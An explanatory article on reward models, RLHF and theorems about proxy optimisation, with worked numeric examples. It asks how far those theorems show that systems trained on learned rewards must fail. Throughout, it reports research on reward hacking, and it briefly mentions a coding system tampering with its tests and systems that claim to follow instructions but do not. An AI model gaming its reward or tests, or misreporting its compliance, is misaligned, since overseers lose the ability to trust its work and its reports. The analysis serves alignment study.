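# Do Impossibility Theorems about Proxies Imply That AI Systems Trained on Learned Reward Models Will Fail?

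## How reward models are learned and what the theorems claim

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer, then train a second system, usually a language model, to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Liu, Shi and Sun still treat this procedure as the standard framework in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

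A reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgements, so its scores only approximate what people want. An output's *true reward* is the score it deserves by the standard people actually care about, which usually nobody can measure directly. A *proxy* is any measurable score that developers optimise in its place. Goodhart's law is an old adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Over the past several years, researchers have turned versions of it into theorems, some of which look like proofs that optimising an imperfect proxy must end badly. How much these theorems imply about real systems depends on the training procedure and on what counts as ending badly.

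### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the procedure for one task, summarising Reddit posts. They hired labellers, showed them a post with two candidate summaries, and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset of the pairs, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

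To build the reward model, the team took a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until differences between these numbers predict the human choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers the first is

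$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asks who the South African president is; one model answers Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person prefers the second answer. If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, which comes to 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the Ramaphosa score and lower the Zuma score.

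The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries.

The fitted model makes mistakes that a person would not. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added the sentence "What should I do?" A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original summary higher in only 34.3% of pairs, while one with 6.7 billion did so in 74.5%. A policy trained against the smaller model could therefore raise its score by adding pointless questions to its summaries.

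### Optimising against the scores

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs. The *reference policy* is the same model before it is optimized against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

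Developers rarely let this run without restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the move by KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt and $y$ an output. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, over the outputs that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new policy never produces the worse half of the old policy's outputs and doubles the probability of each output in the better half, it has moved log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

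Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model learned from, where the model's scores are more trustworthy.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the exact form of the best solution to this trade-off, which multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. When $\beta$ is 0.5, a score advantage of 1.5 multiplies the odds of one output over another by $e^3$, or about 20. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises that factor to more than three million. An actual PPO run only approximates this solution.

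Best-of-N sampling is a cruder method which changes no parameters at all. The reference policy produces N outputs, and the one with the highest score goes to the user. Picking the winner still defines a new policy, and its distance from the reference has a standard value:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 8,192, the logarithm is 9.01 and the fraction is just under 1, so the distance is about 8.0 nats. Each further doubling of N adds only about 0.69 nats, so the number of samples needed grows quickly with distance. 1,000 samples give about 6 nats, and 60,000 give about 10.

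The formula appears in a footnote to the 2020 summarisation paper, and many later papers used it as an equality. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of any number of samples can at most produce the better output every time, so the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 8.0 at N = 8,192. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. If no single output has a probability above one in ten billion, their bound puts the error at N = 8,192 below 0.014 nats. The formula is therefore probably fine for long free-form text, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

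KL divergence is the usual measure of the amount of optimisation, but the same KL can correspond to different amounts under different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to reach over-optimisation, where the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls.

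### Learned scores and coded checks

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes RLHF, which fits a reward network to human choices, from two related methods. One replaces the human judges with an AI model and otherwise keeps the same mathematics. The other uses a *programmatic scorer*, a coded check such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem.

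A programmatic scorer is still a proxy, since code can pass its tests and be wrong, and a correct final answer can follow from invalid reasoning. But its flaws differ in kind from those of a learned reward model, which has errors in unknown places across all the text it never saw in training. A unit test does exactly what its code specifies, and its gaps are the cases the programmer left out. A theorem about arbitrary proxies covers both kinds of reward. An experiment in which a coding system tampers with its tests is direct evidence only about programmatic scorers, and applying its result to learned reward models requires a further argument. Developers also mix the two kinds of reward in a single training run, which makes it harder to trace a failure to either.

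### What counts as failure

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss from optimising a proxy. *Ideal loss* is the true reward of the best achievable policy minus the true reward after proxy optimisation. *Actual loss* is the true reward at the starting point minus the true reward after proxy optimisation, so it is positive only if optimisation lowered the true reward.

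Neth gives a small example in which maximising a proxy does not maximise the true reward. The true reward is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. Resources are limited, so $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. Splitting them evenly gives the highest total, about 6.64, with happiness and beauty each at about 3.32. If only happiness can be measured and someone maximises it alone, beauty drops to zero and the total is only about 4.25, all of it happiness.

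The ideal loss is about 2.4 from any starting point, but the actual loss depends on where one starts. If both goods start at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, a loss of 1.75. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy leaves everybody slightly better off. In the second case, the proxy "failed" only in the sense that something better was available, which is true of nearly every tool in use.

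*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot running on an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The lower benchmark is the true reward that results when a highly capable agent maximises the best reward function that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two. For a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid, the upper benchmark is the value of the grid as people run it today.

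By this definition, a chatbot whose answers have become longer and somewhat worse has an actual loss but is far from a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues note that most recorded cases of reward hacking, or *proxy gaming* (behaviour that raises the proxy score by means its designers did not want), are benign. However, some other work in the field uses "catastrophe" to mean human extinction.

### The inference in five steps

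Some writers go straight from the proxy to the failure. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", the bottleneck being the reduction of complex human aims to a simple score. Written out in full, the argument that a system trained on a learned reward model will fail has five steps:

1. The proxy is imperfect: it ranks some outputs or policies differently from the true reward.
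2. There is a policy that scores highly on the proxy and does harm by the true reward.
3. Training reaches that policy, or one much like it.
4. The harm outweighs whatever the optimisation gained.
5. Nobody notices and corrects it in time.

The first step is that learned reward models are imperfect. The pointless "What should I do?" shows this for one reward model, and nobody seriously claims that any learned reward model is perfect. The second step concerns what exists among the possible policies, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to end up with such a policy.

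The third step depends on the optimiser and the reference policy. Suppose a harmful output has a reference probability of one in a billion and the highest score of all. Best-of-N with N = 8,192 would return it about eight times in a million prompts. If the flaw is instead a habit found in one sample in fifty, practically every batch of 8,192 contains an example, and best-of-N will return whichever output the reward model overrates most. Reinforcement learning can go further than these calculations suggest, because it can make an initially rare behaviour more common over many updates.

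The fourth step's requirement depends on which sense of failure is meant, and a positive ideal loss does not meet it. The fifth step is about people and institutions. The pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues already allows some correction, since the team could collect new comparisons of the new policy's outputs and refit the reward model. Marklund and colleagues also say that designers can typically resolve a case of reward hacking by modifying the objective, but their theorem is about an objective that stays fixed.

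The theorems address different steps of this chain, and their claims differ in strength. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, *some* catastrophic proxy exists. It adds that not all proxies are catastrophic and that the one in the proof is not a natural one. A 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), covers *every* proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. If the set of available policies is rich enough, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For finite sets of policies, however, a companion theorem guarantees a safe and non-trivial proxy under a mild condition. Both are about the second step. Marklund and colleagues work with an *average*, the expected true reward over possible environments and goals. They assume the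 third step, because their agent is capable enough to find the proxy's maximum.

Other results hold in a *limit*. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), whatever the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible value if optimisation converges. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) formulates a similar hypothesis, that virtually any goal "pursued to the extreme" ends in human extinction, and distinguishes it from a prediction that this will happen and from any estimate of how much optimisation it would take. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives no rate of convergence without further assumptions about the path that optimisation takes. A training run stops after a finite number of updates, and a theorem of this kind does not show whether the true reward is then higher or lower than at the start.

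## Proxies that leave something out

The simplest argument against imperfect proxies is about ties. A *non-injective proxy* gives the same score to some outcomes that differ. If one of two tied outcomes is better, maximising the score cannot favour it, regardless of the optimiser or the amount of training.

The argument does not show that anyone is harmed. Two answers may differ only in whether they use the word "large" or "big", and a proxy that gives them the same score loses nothing. Harm can also occur without a tie. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9, diverting only one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the train, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. The proxy gives the first three outcomes their true values but gives the crash 1.0. The proxy is injective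 because no two outcomes share a score, yet maximising it makes the trains crash.

### What a tie costs

Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain, and a language model could give four answers. One is fluent and detailed but recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which gives off chlorine gas. The proxy measures only fluency and detail, so it gives this answer the same score as the correct one.

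| Answer | True reward | Proxy | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: partial help | 2 | 1 | 0.299 |
| C: correct method | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| D: dangerous method | −5 | 2 | 0.001 |

An optimiser that maximises the proxy and flips a coin between C and D gets an average true reward of (3 − 5)/2 = −1. Picking one of the four answers at random would give an average of 0, so by this comparison the optimisation did harm.

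But RLHF does not flip coins between top-scoring answers. The ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. C and D have the same score and therefore the same multiplier, so C stays 200 times as likely as D however weak the penalty becomes. As $\beta$ approaches zero, A and B disappear and the average true reward approaches

$$\frac{0.2 \times 3 + 0.001 \times (-5)}{0.201} \approx 2.96$$

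The reference policy averages about 1.19 and the best possible answer is worth 3, so the tie costs almost nothing.

If D's score rises from 2 to 2.1, the average at $\beta = 0.1$ is still 2.89. At $\beta = 0.01$, the extra 0.1 multiplies the odds of D against C by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. D becomes 110 times as likely as C, and the average falls to −4.93. So when the penalty is weak enough, a slight misranking can sharply lower the average even though a tie did not. A learned reward model is more likely to misrank two texts slightly than to tie them, because it outputs a real number and will almost never give two different texts exactly the same score. Exact ties are common with programmatic scorers, many of which return only 0 or 1.

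Even the loss from the coin flip came from misranking, because the proxy places D above A and B, which are both better. If a higher proxy score never went with a lower true reward, optimisation would multiply each answer's probability by a factor that never falls as true reward rises, and this cannot lower the average true reward. Ties alone can therefore produce an ideal loss but no actual loss.

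The protection from the KL penalty depends on the reference policy. If the reference probabilities of C and D were swapped, the same formula would give −4.96. The protection also depends on training finding the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines rewards of 0 or 1, which score all passing outputs equally. Without a KL penalty, all policies that produce only passing outputs score equally well, including one that always repeats a single passing answer. With the penalty, the ideal solution approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

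A real network may be unable to represent that solution. Dymetman's toy model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The policy has access only to the previous token, so it can't use the first token when it picks the last. At $\beta = 0.2$, training puts 97% of the probability on three of the nine passing sequences, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on just one. Dymetman presents the general version of this collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that, with equal rewards and weak regularisation, even the ideal target tends to concentrate its probability. In the drain example, that target fortunately puts 99.5% on C, but a policy that collapses for other reasons might end up on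 D.

### Same best outcome, same order, same lotteries

How accurate a proxy has to be depends on how it is used. The weakest requirement is that the proxy and the true reward have the same best outcome. This is enough for an optimiser that always reaches the maximum, but it gives little assurance for one that stops short of it. For example, if a proxy scores A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 10 and 9, the correct method, C, comes first, but the dangerous one, D, is a close second.

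A stronger requirement is that the proxy rank all outcomes in the true order of preference. Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it fails to do this. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-N, which uses the scores only to find the highest one.

The strongest demand concerns lotteries, which yield each outcome with some probability. A policy is a lottery over outputs, and reinforcement learning maximises its average score. Suppose D, A, B and C have the scores −1, 0, 1 and 10, which is the correct order. A coin flip between C and D has an average proxy score of 4.5, well above the 1 that B scores. Its average true reward is −1, and B's is 2. To rank every lottery correctly, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. (The unhackability theorem restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares policies, so it is about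 lotteries too.)

A proxy that ranks the answers to a single prompt correctly still gives some protection, because the ideal KL-penalised policy then cannot do worse on that prompt than the reference policy. But one network answers all prompts with the same parameters, so training may make the answer to one prompt worse while improving the answer to another. Whether this trade-off raises the overall score depends on the sizes of the score differences.

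### Features that compete for resources

A proxy can omit something and still correctly rank the options that matter. The omission does systematic harm only if raising the proxy comes at the expense of what it leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the foundational result on this tradeoff to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that agents shift their effort towards measurable tasks.

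*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models the same competition. The state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ features, such as happiness and beauty, and the true reward $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with each feature, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible. Every feature has a lower bound. The proxy depends on fewer than $L$ features and rises with each one it includes. The optimiser can take any route through the feasible states as long as it eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value.

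Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound. If an unmentioned feature were still above its bound, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources for a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell comment that this "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example in which it is optimal. Two features $x$ and $y$ must satisfy $x + y \le 5$, the true reward is $x + 2y$, and the proxy is $y$ alone. A unit of resources always adds more to the true reward when it goes to $y$, so driving $x$ to its lower bound maximizes both the proxy and the true reward.

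To guarantee harm, the second theorem needs a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness. For every number $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which for sets of this kind means closed and bounded. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worse than $u$. The condition holds exactly when the following is true for every $u$, every proxy of this kind and every unmentioned feature: if that feature's lower bound is low enough, optimisation ends with a true reward of $u$ or less.

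In Neth's example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ are subject to the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy gives beauty no weight. Maximising happiness alone therefore pushes beauty down to its lower bound. If that bound is zero, the true reward is about 4.25. If it is −10, happiness is only 0.07 higher, and the true reward falls to about −5.7. Lowering the bound to −100 adds practically no happiness and brings the true reward below −95.

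Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a content recommender. The true reward is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. True reward rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting value, and the same happens with every other pair of features. The simulation starts from a chronological or random ranking, which they assume gives high diversity and well-being, so both can fall a long way.

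### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth has two objections to Compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. One is that the theorem guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, which it might not be. For example, when beauty has a lower bound of zero, Compactness holds, but starting at (2, 2) still leads to a small gain.

The route matters as well as the end point. At (2, 2) some resources are unused, and an optimiser that uses these first can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which brings the true reward to 6. Beauty then falls to zero, and the true reward drops to 4.25. This drop is over-optimisation, even though the true reward ends slightly above its starting value of 4. From (3, 3) the same kind of route raises the true reward from 6 to about 6.58 before it falls to 4.25, so the optimiser ends below where it started unless someone stops it early.

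Neth's other objection is that Compactness rules out any true reward with a lowest possible value. If $U$ never falls below some number, then for a small enough $u$ the condition $U(s) \ge u$ excludes nothing, and the remaining set is unbounded. Even a true reward graded from one to ten violates Compactness. In his example, Neth passes the sum $x + y$ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes every number into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. Maximising happiness still leads to the same poor corner, but the theorem no longer applies. Compactness is therefore the wrong test for ordinary harm, though the example doesn't refute the theorem. The theorem concludes that harm is *unlimited*, which is impossible if the true reward has a minimum.

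Neth proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where the true reward is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state where that feature is at its bound is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that the ideal loss is positive, and Actual Balance implies that the actual loss is positive. The happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state has both features at about 3.32. No feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so the example satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not if it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

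These conditions also assume less about the true reward. Minimal Balance refers only to the best states, so it still holds after any change to the true reward that keeps those states the best. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better. Compactness requires more, since the sigmoid preserves the ranking but breaks the condition.

The claim that trained systems fail depends on Actual Balance, a condition that comes close to assuming that conclusion. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. If papers of no significance would leave the department worse off than it is today, however many it published, then a process that drives significance to the minimum must leave it worse off. This inference is uncontroversial, but we would still need to show, for any particular system, that some omitted feature is that important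 and that optimisation will drive it that low.

Neth's results are also about the long run, and they don't show how much optimisation it takes to get from (2, 2) to the peak at 6, or from there to the corner.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove positive results. If the optimiser can hold every unmentioned feature at its starting value, and the proxy weighs the remaining features as the true reward does, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true reward. They also let a person update the proxy at regular intervals. If the optimiser never wastes resources and moves slowly enough, a proxy made of the features that currently matter most guarantees improvement until too many features matter equally. A method that combines both ideas converges to the best state. Neth objects that people used a proxy because some features were hard to measure, and this requires them to measure those features.

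The KL penalty in RLHF only loosely resembles the first of these remedies. It discourages any change to the distribution of outputs, including changes that the reward model ignores, without anyone having to list them. This is why the ideal policy in the drain example stayed safe although the proxy contained nothing about chemistry. The penalised objective is therefore not the kind of proxy that the first theorem covers.

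### Whether a reward model is a subset proxy

Neth uses the term *subset proxy* for a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter. A reward model takes the entire prompt and answer as input, and any word can change its score, so its design doesn't exclude any of the text. It is more likely to give features the wrong weight than to leave them out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies *tradeoff proxies*, which increase with every feature people care about but trade one feature for another at the wrong rate. A state is on the Pareto frontier if no feature can increase without another decreasing. When the feasible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy drives the true reward to $\eta$ or below if and only if the true reward is $\eta$ or less at some state on this frontier. In one example, the proxy rewards a restaurant's agent for both the number of meals served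 and customer satisfaction, but if it weights meals heavily enough, the agent still sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

The theorem is about the worst tradeoff proxy, and an example with happiness and beauty shows how lopsided that proxy's weights must be. The true reward weighs the two equally and has a maximum of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that gives happiness twice the weight of beauty leads to a state worth 6.47, only slightly less. At ten times the weight, the state is worth 5.05. Beauty falls to zero only at 19 times the weight, where the result is the same as leaving beauty out. Starting from (3, 3), which is worth 6, optimizing the proxy with double weight still improves the state, but optimizing the one with tenfold weight makes it worse. The size of a reward model's errors therefore matters a great deal when the model includes every feature, and the theorems about omitted features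 give no information about that size.

Learned reward models can also be wrong in a way that fits neither description. The small model that gave higher scores to summaries ending in "What should I do?" rewarded something that added no value. Neth discusses *correlated proxies*, where people care about one feature but measure another because the two usually go together. The first theorem extends to these, since its proof only requires that the proxy rise with the features it includes.

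A reward model learns from labellers' choices, so if no labeller ever checks whether a cited source exists, the model can learn about that only through whatever correlates with it. Other facts are not in the text at all. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then don't. It assumes that the user's benefit depends only on what the system does, that the reward depends only on what it writes, and that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Some texts then earn the same reward whether or not the system followed the instructions. The paper calls its theorem "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability", but equal rewards alone don't imply systematic failure. To reach that conclusion, the theorem also assumes training dynamics that reward verbal helpfulness.

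The first theorem's resource constraint is harder to apply to language models than its assumption that the proxy omits some features. The theorem works because lowering an unmentioned feature frees resources for a mentioned one. A summary with a strict word limit fits this well, since words used on one point are not available for another. Politeness and accuracy do not compete in this way, so a reward model that overvalues politeness does not steadily push against accuracy. The best fit is probably an agent with a limited number of steps, whose reward model receives only its final report. The agent cannot use the steps it takes to check its work to make the report more impressive, and the checking itself adds no reward.

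## Theorems that a harmful policy always exists

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply only when features compete for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) dropped that condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They found that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, for nearly every proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

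### Rewards that never disagree

Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy score of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a *trivial* proxy, which gives every policy the same score, is unhackable. An *equivalent* proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, is also unhackable. The remaining question is whether any other proxy is unhackable.

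Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). Ignoring small differences in value can be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, a proxy that scores each at 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

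In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also skip a room at random, even the proxy that counts two of the three rooms fails. That proxy leaves out the kitchen, so cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

The main theorem generalises this. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on a set of policies are equivalent if that set contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. One example is the set of all policies that give every action a nonzero probability.

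The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin before it starts. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable, they must share a best policy, since otherwise switching from the best policy by the true reward to the best by the proxy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. They must share a worst policy for the same reason. Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, and rescale both rewards to run from 0 to 1. Then $\pi_\lambda$ has the value $\lambda$ on both scales. Now suppose that some other policy has a proxy score of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.6. The mix with $\lambda = 0.7$ scores 0.7 on both, so switching from the mix to the other policy raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1. To avoid this, every policy must have the same value on both scales, which makes the rewards equivalent.

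A policy without memory cannot follow such a mix. In a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction once and sticking to it, but a policy without memory would have to choose again at every step. Skalse and colleagues extend the proof to this case using *visit counts*, the expected (discounted) number of times a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem using gradients. If a small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other, it produces a hackable pair, and if no small change does, the two rewards must rank all policies alike. The coin-toss proof is enough for language models, because a language model conditions on everything it has written, so its next-word probabilities can in principle reproduce any mix of two distributions over answers.

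### The exception for finite sets

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomise, there are unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Their original statement required only two policies with different visit counts, and this condition is slightly too weak. With just two policies, any proxy either ranks them as the true reward does (and is equivalent), reverses them (and is hackable) or ties them (and is trivial).

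*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the corrected version, which requires that the visit counts of the policies do not all lie on one line. Every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. For a choice between three fixed answers worth 0, 2 and 3, one such proxy scores them 0, 3 and 3. Unhackability rules out actual loss but not ideal loss, since maximising this proxy may produce the answer worth 2 instead of the one worth 3.

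The exception helps little in practice, since training adjusts probabilities continuously. Considering only good policies, or only those that rarely randomise, doesn't exclude the troublesome ones. A corollary by Skalse and colleagues shows that the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that take one action in each state with at least, say, 99% probability.

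A computer with finite precision can represent only finitely many policies, so the exception technically applies to every real network. But the safe proxy it guarantees may be useless. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite and stops when two policies first tie. If the policies are close together, this can happen almost immediately, leaving a proxy that is practically the same as the true reward. A developer would also have to know the true reward to construct this proxy.

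Even when the set of policies is very small, the options for simplifying a reward are limited. An environment with two states and two actions has four policies that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable orderings of these four. In each of the 12, a simplified reward can tie only two of the six pairs of policies without tying all four policies.

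### How much a hackable proxy matters

Under the theorem, every proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Both policies can score close to the proxy's maximum, by the corollary. This gives a weak form of the second step in the argument for failure, that some high-scoring policy does harm. It is weak because the harm is only relative to the other policy, which might be one that nobody would ever have reached, and both policies might be far better than the starting point.

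The harm can also be negligible. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01 on any answer, no change of policy that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by more than 0.02. Such a proxy is still hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. The paper studies errors in an agent's predictions of what its actions will do, and for these it proposes a graded definition that ignores reversals below a chosen size.

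Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. One reason is that it treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so a proxy for washing dishes is hackable merely because it gives a low score to solving climate change, which no robot will discover while learning to wash dishes. They also observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Yet they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which does not follow from the theorem. Their practical advice is more modest, which is to train against the learned reward in a controlled setting and validate the resulting policy before deploying it.

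Laidlaw and colleagues define hackability in a way that is closer to what people usually mean by failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy, which means a positive actual loss measured from the reference policy. In the drain example, one proxy ranked all four answers correctly but overrated a coin flip between the best and the worst. That proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues', because its best policy always gives the correct method.

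### One wrong value

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* reverses the order of the quantifiers. It fixes the true reward and a permitted amount of error, then examines whether *some* proxy within that error leads to the worst possible outcome.

In the simplest version, there are finitely many states of the world, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy differs from the true value on at most a given share of the states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimising it harder and harder lowers the expected true value to that of the worst state, for every starting distribution and every kind of optimiser. This definition is relative to the states in the model, so if their values range from 0.6 to 0.7, a "catastrophe" is an outcome worth 0.6.

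The theorem assumes that the states are not all worth the same and that none has the perfect worth of 1. A catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if the permitted share of wrongly scored states allows at least one. One such proxy gives the worst state a score of 1 and every other state its true worth. The worst state is then the proxy's only maximum, so sufficiently strong optimisation ends there.

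The railway junction has four states, so the theorem applies once training tolerates errors on a quarter of them. The true and proxy values below come from the paper's table. The last three columns add a worked example in which an optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by $e^{k \times \text{proxy}}$, the same form as the ideal KL-penalised policy with $k = 1/\beta$. A crash starts with a probability of one in a million.

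| State | True value | Proxy value | Start | k = 10 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.000 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.999 |
| *Average true value* | | | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Moderate optimisation improves the railway, and a crash becomes the most likely outcome only at about k = 133. The theorem guarantees the result in the last column for large enough k, but it does not apply to the result in the column before.

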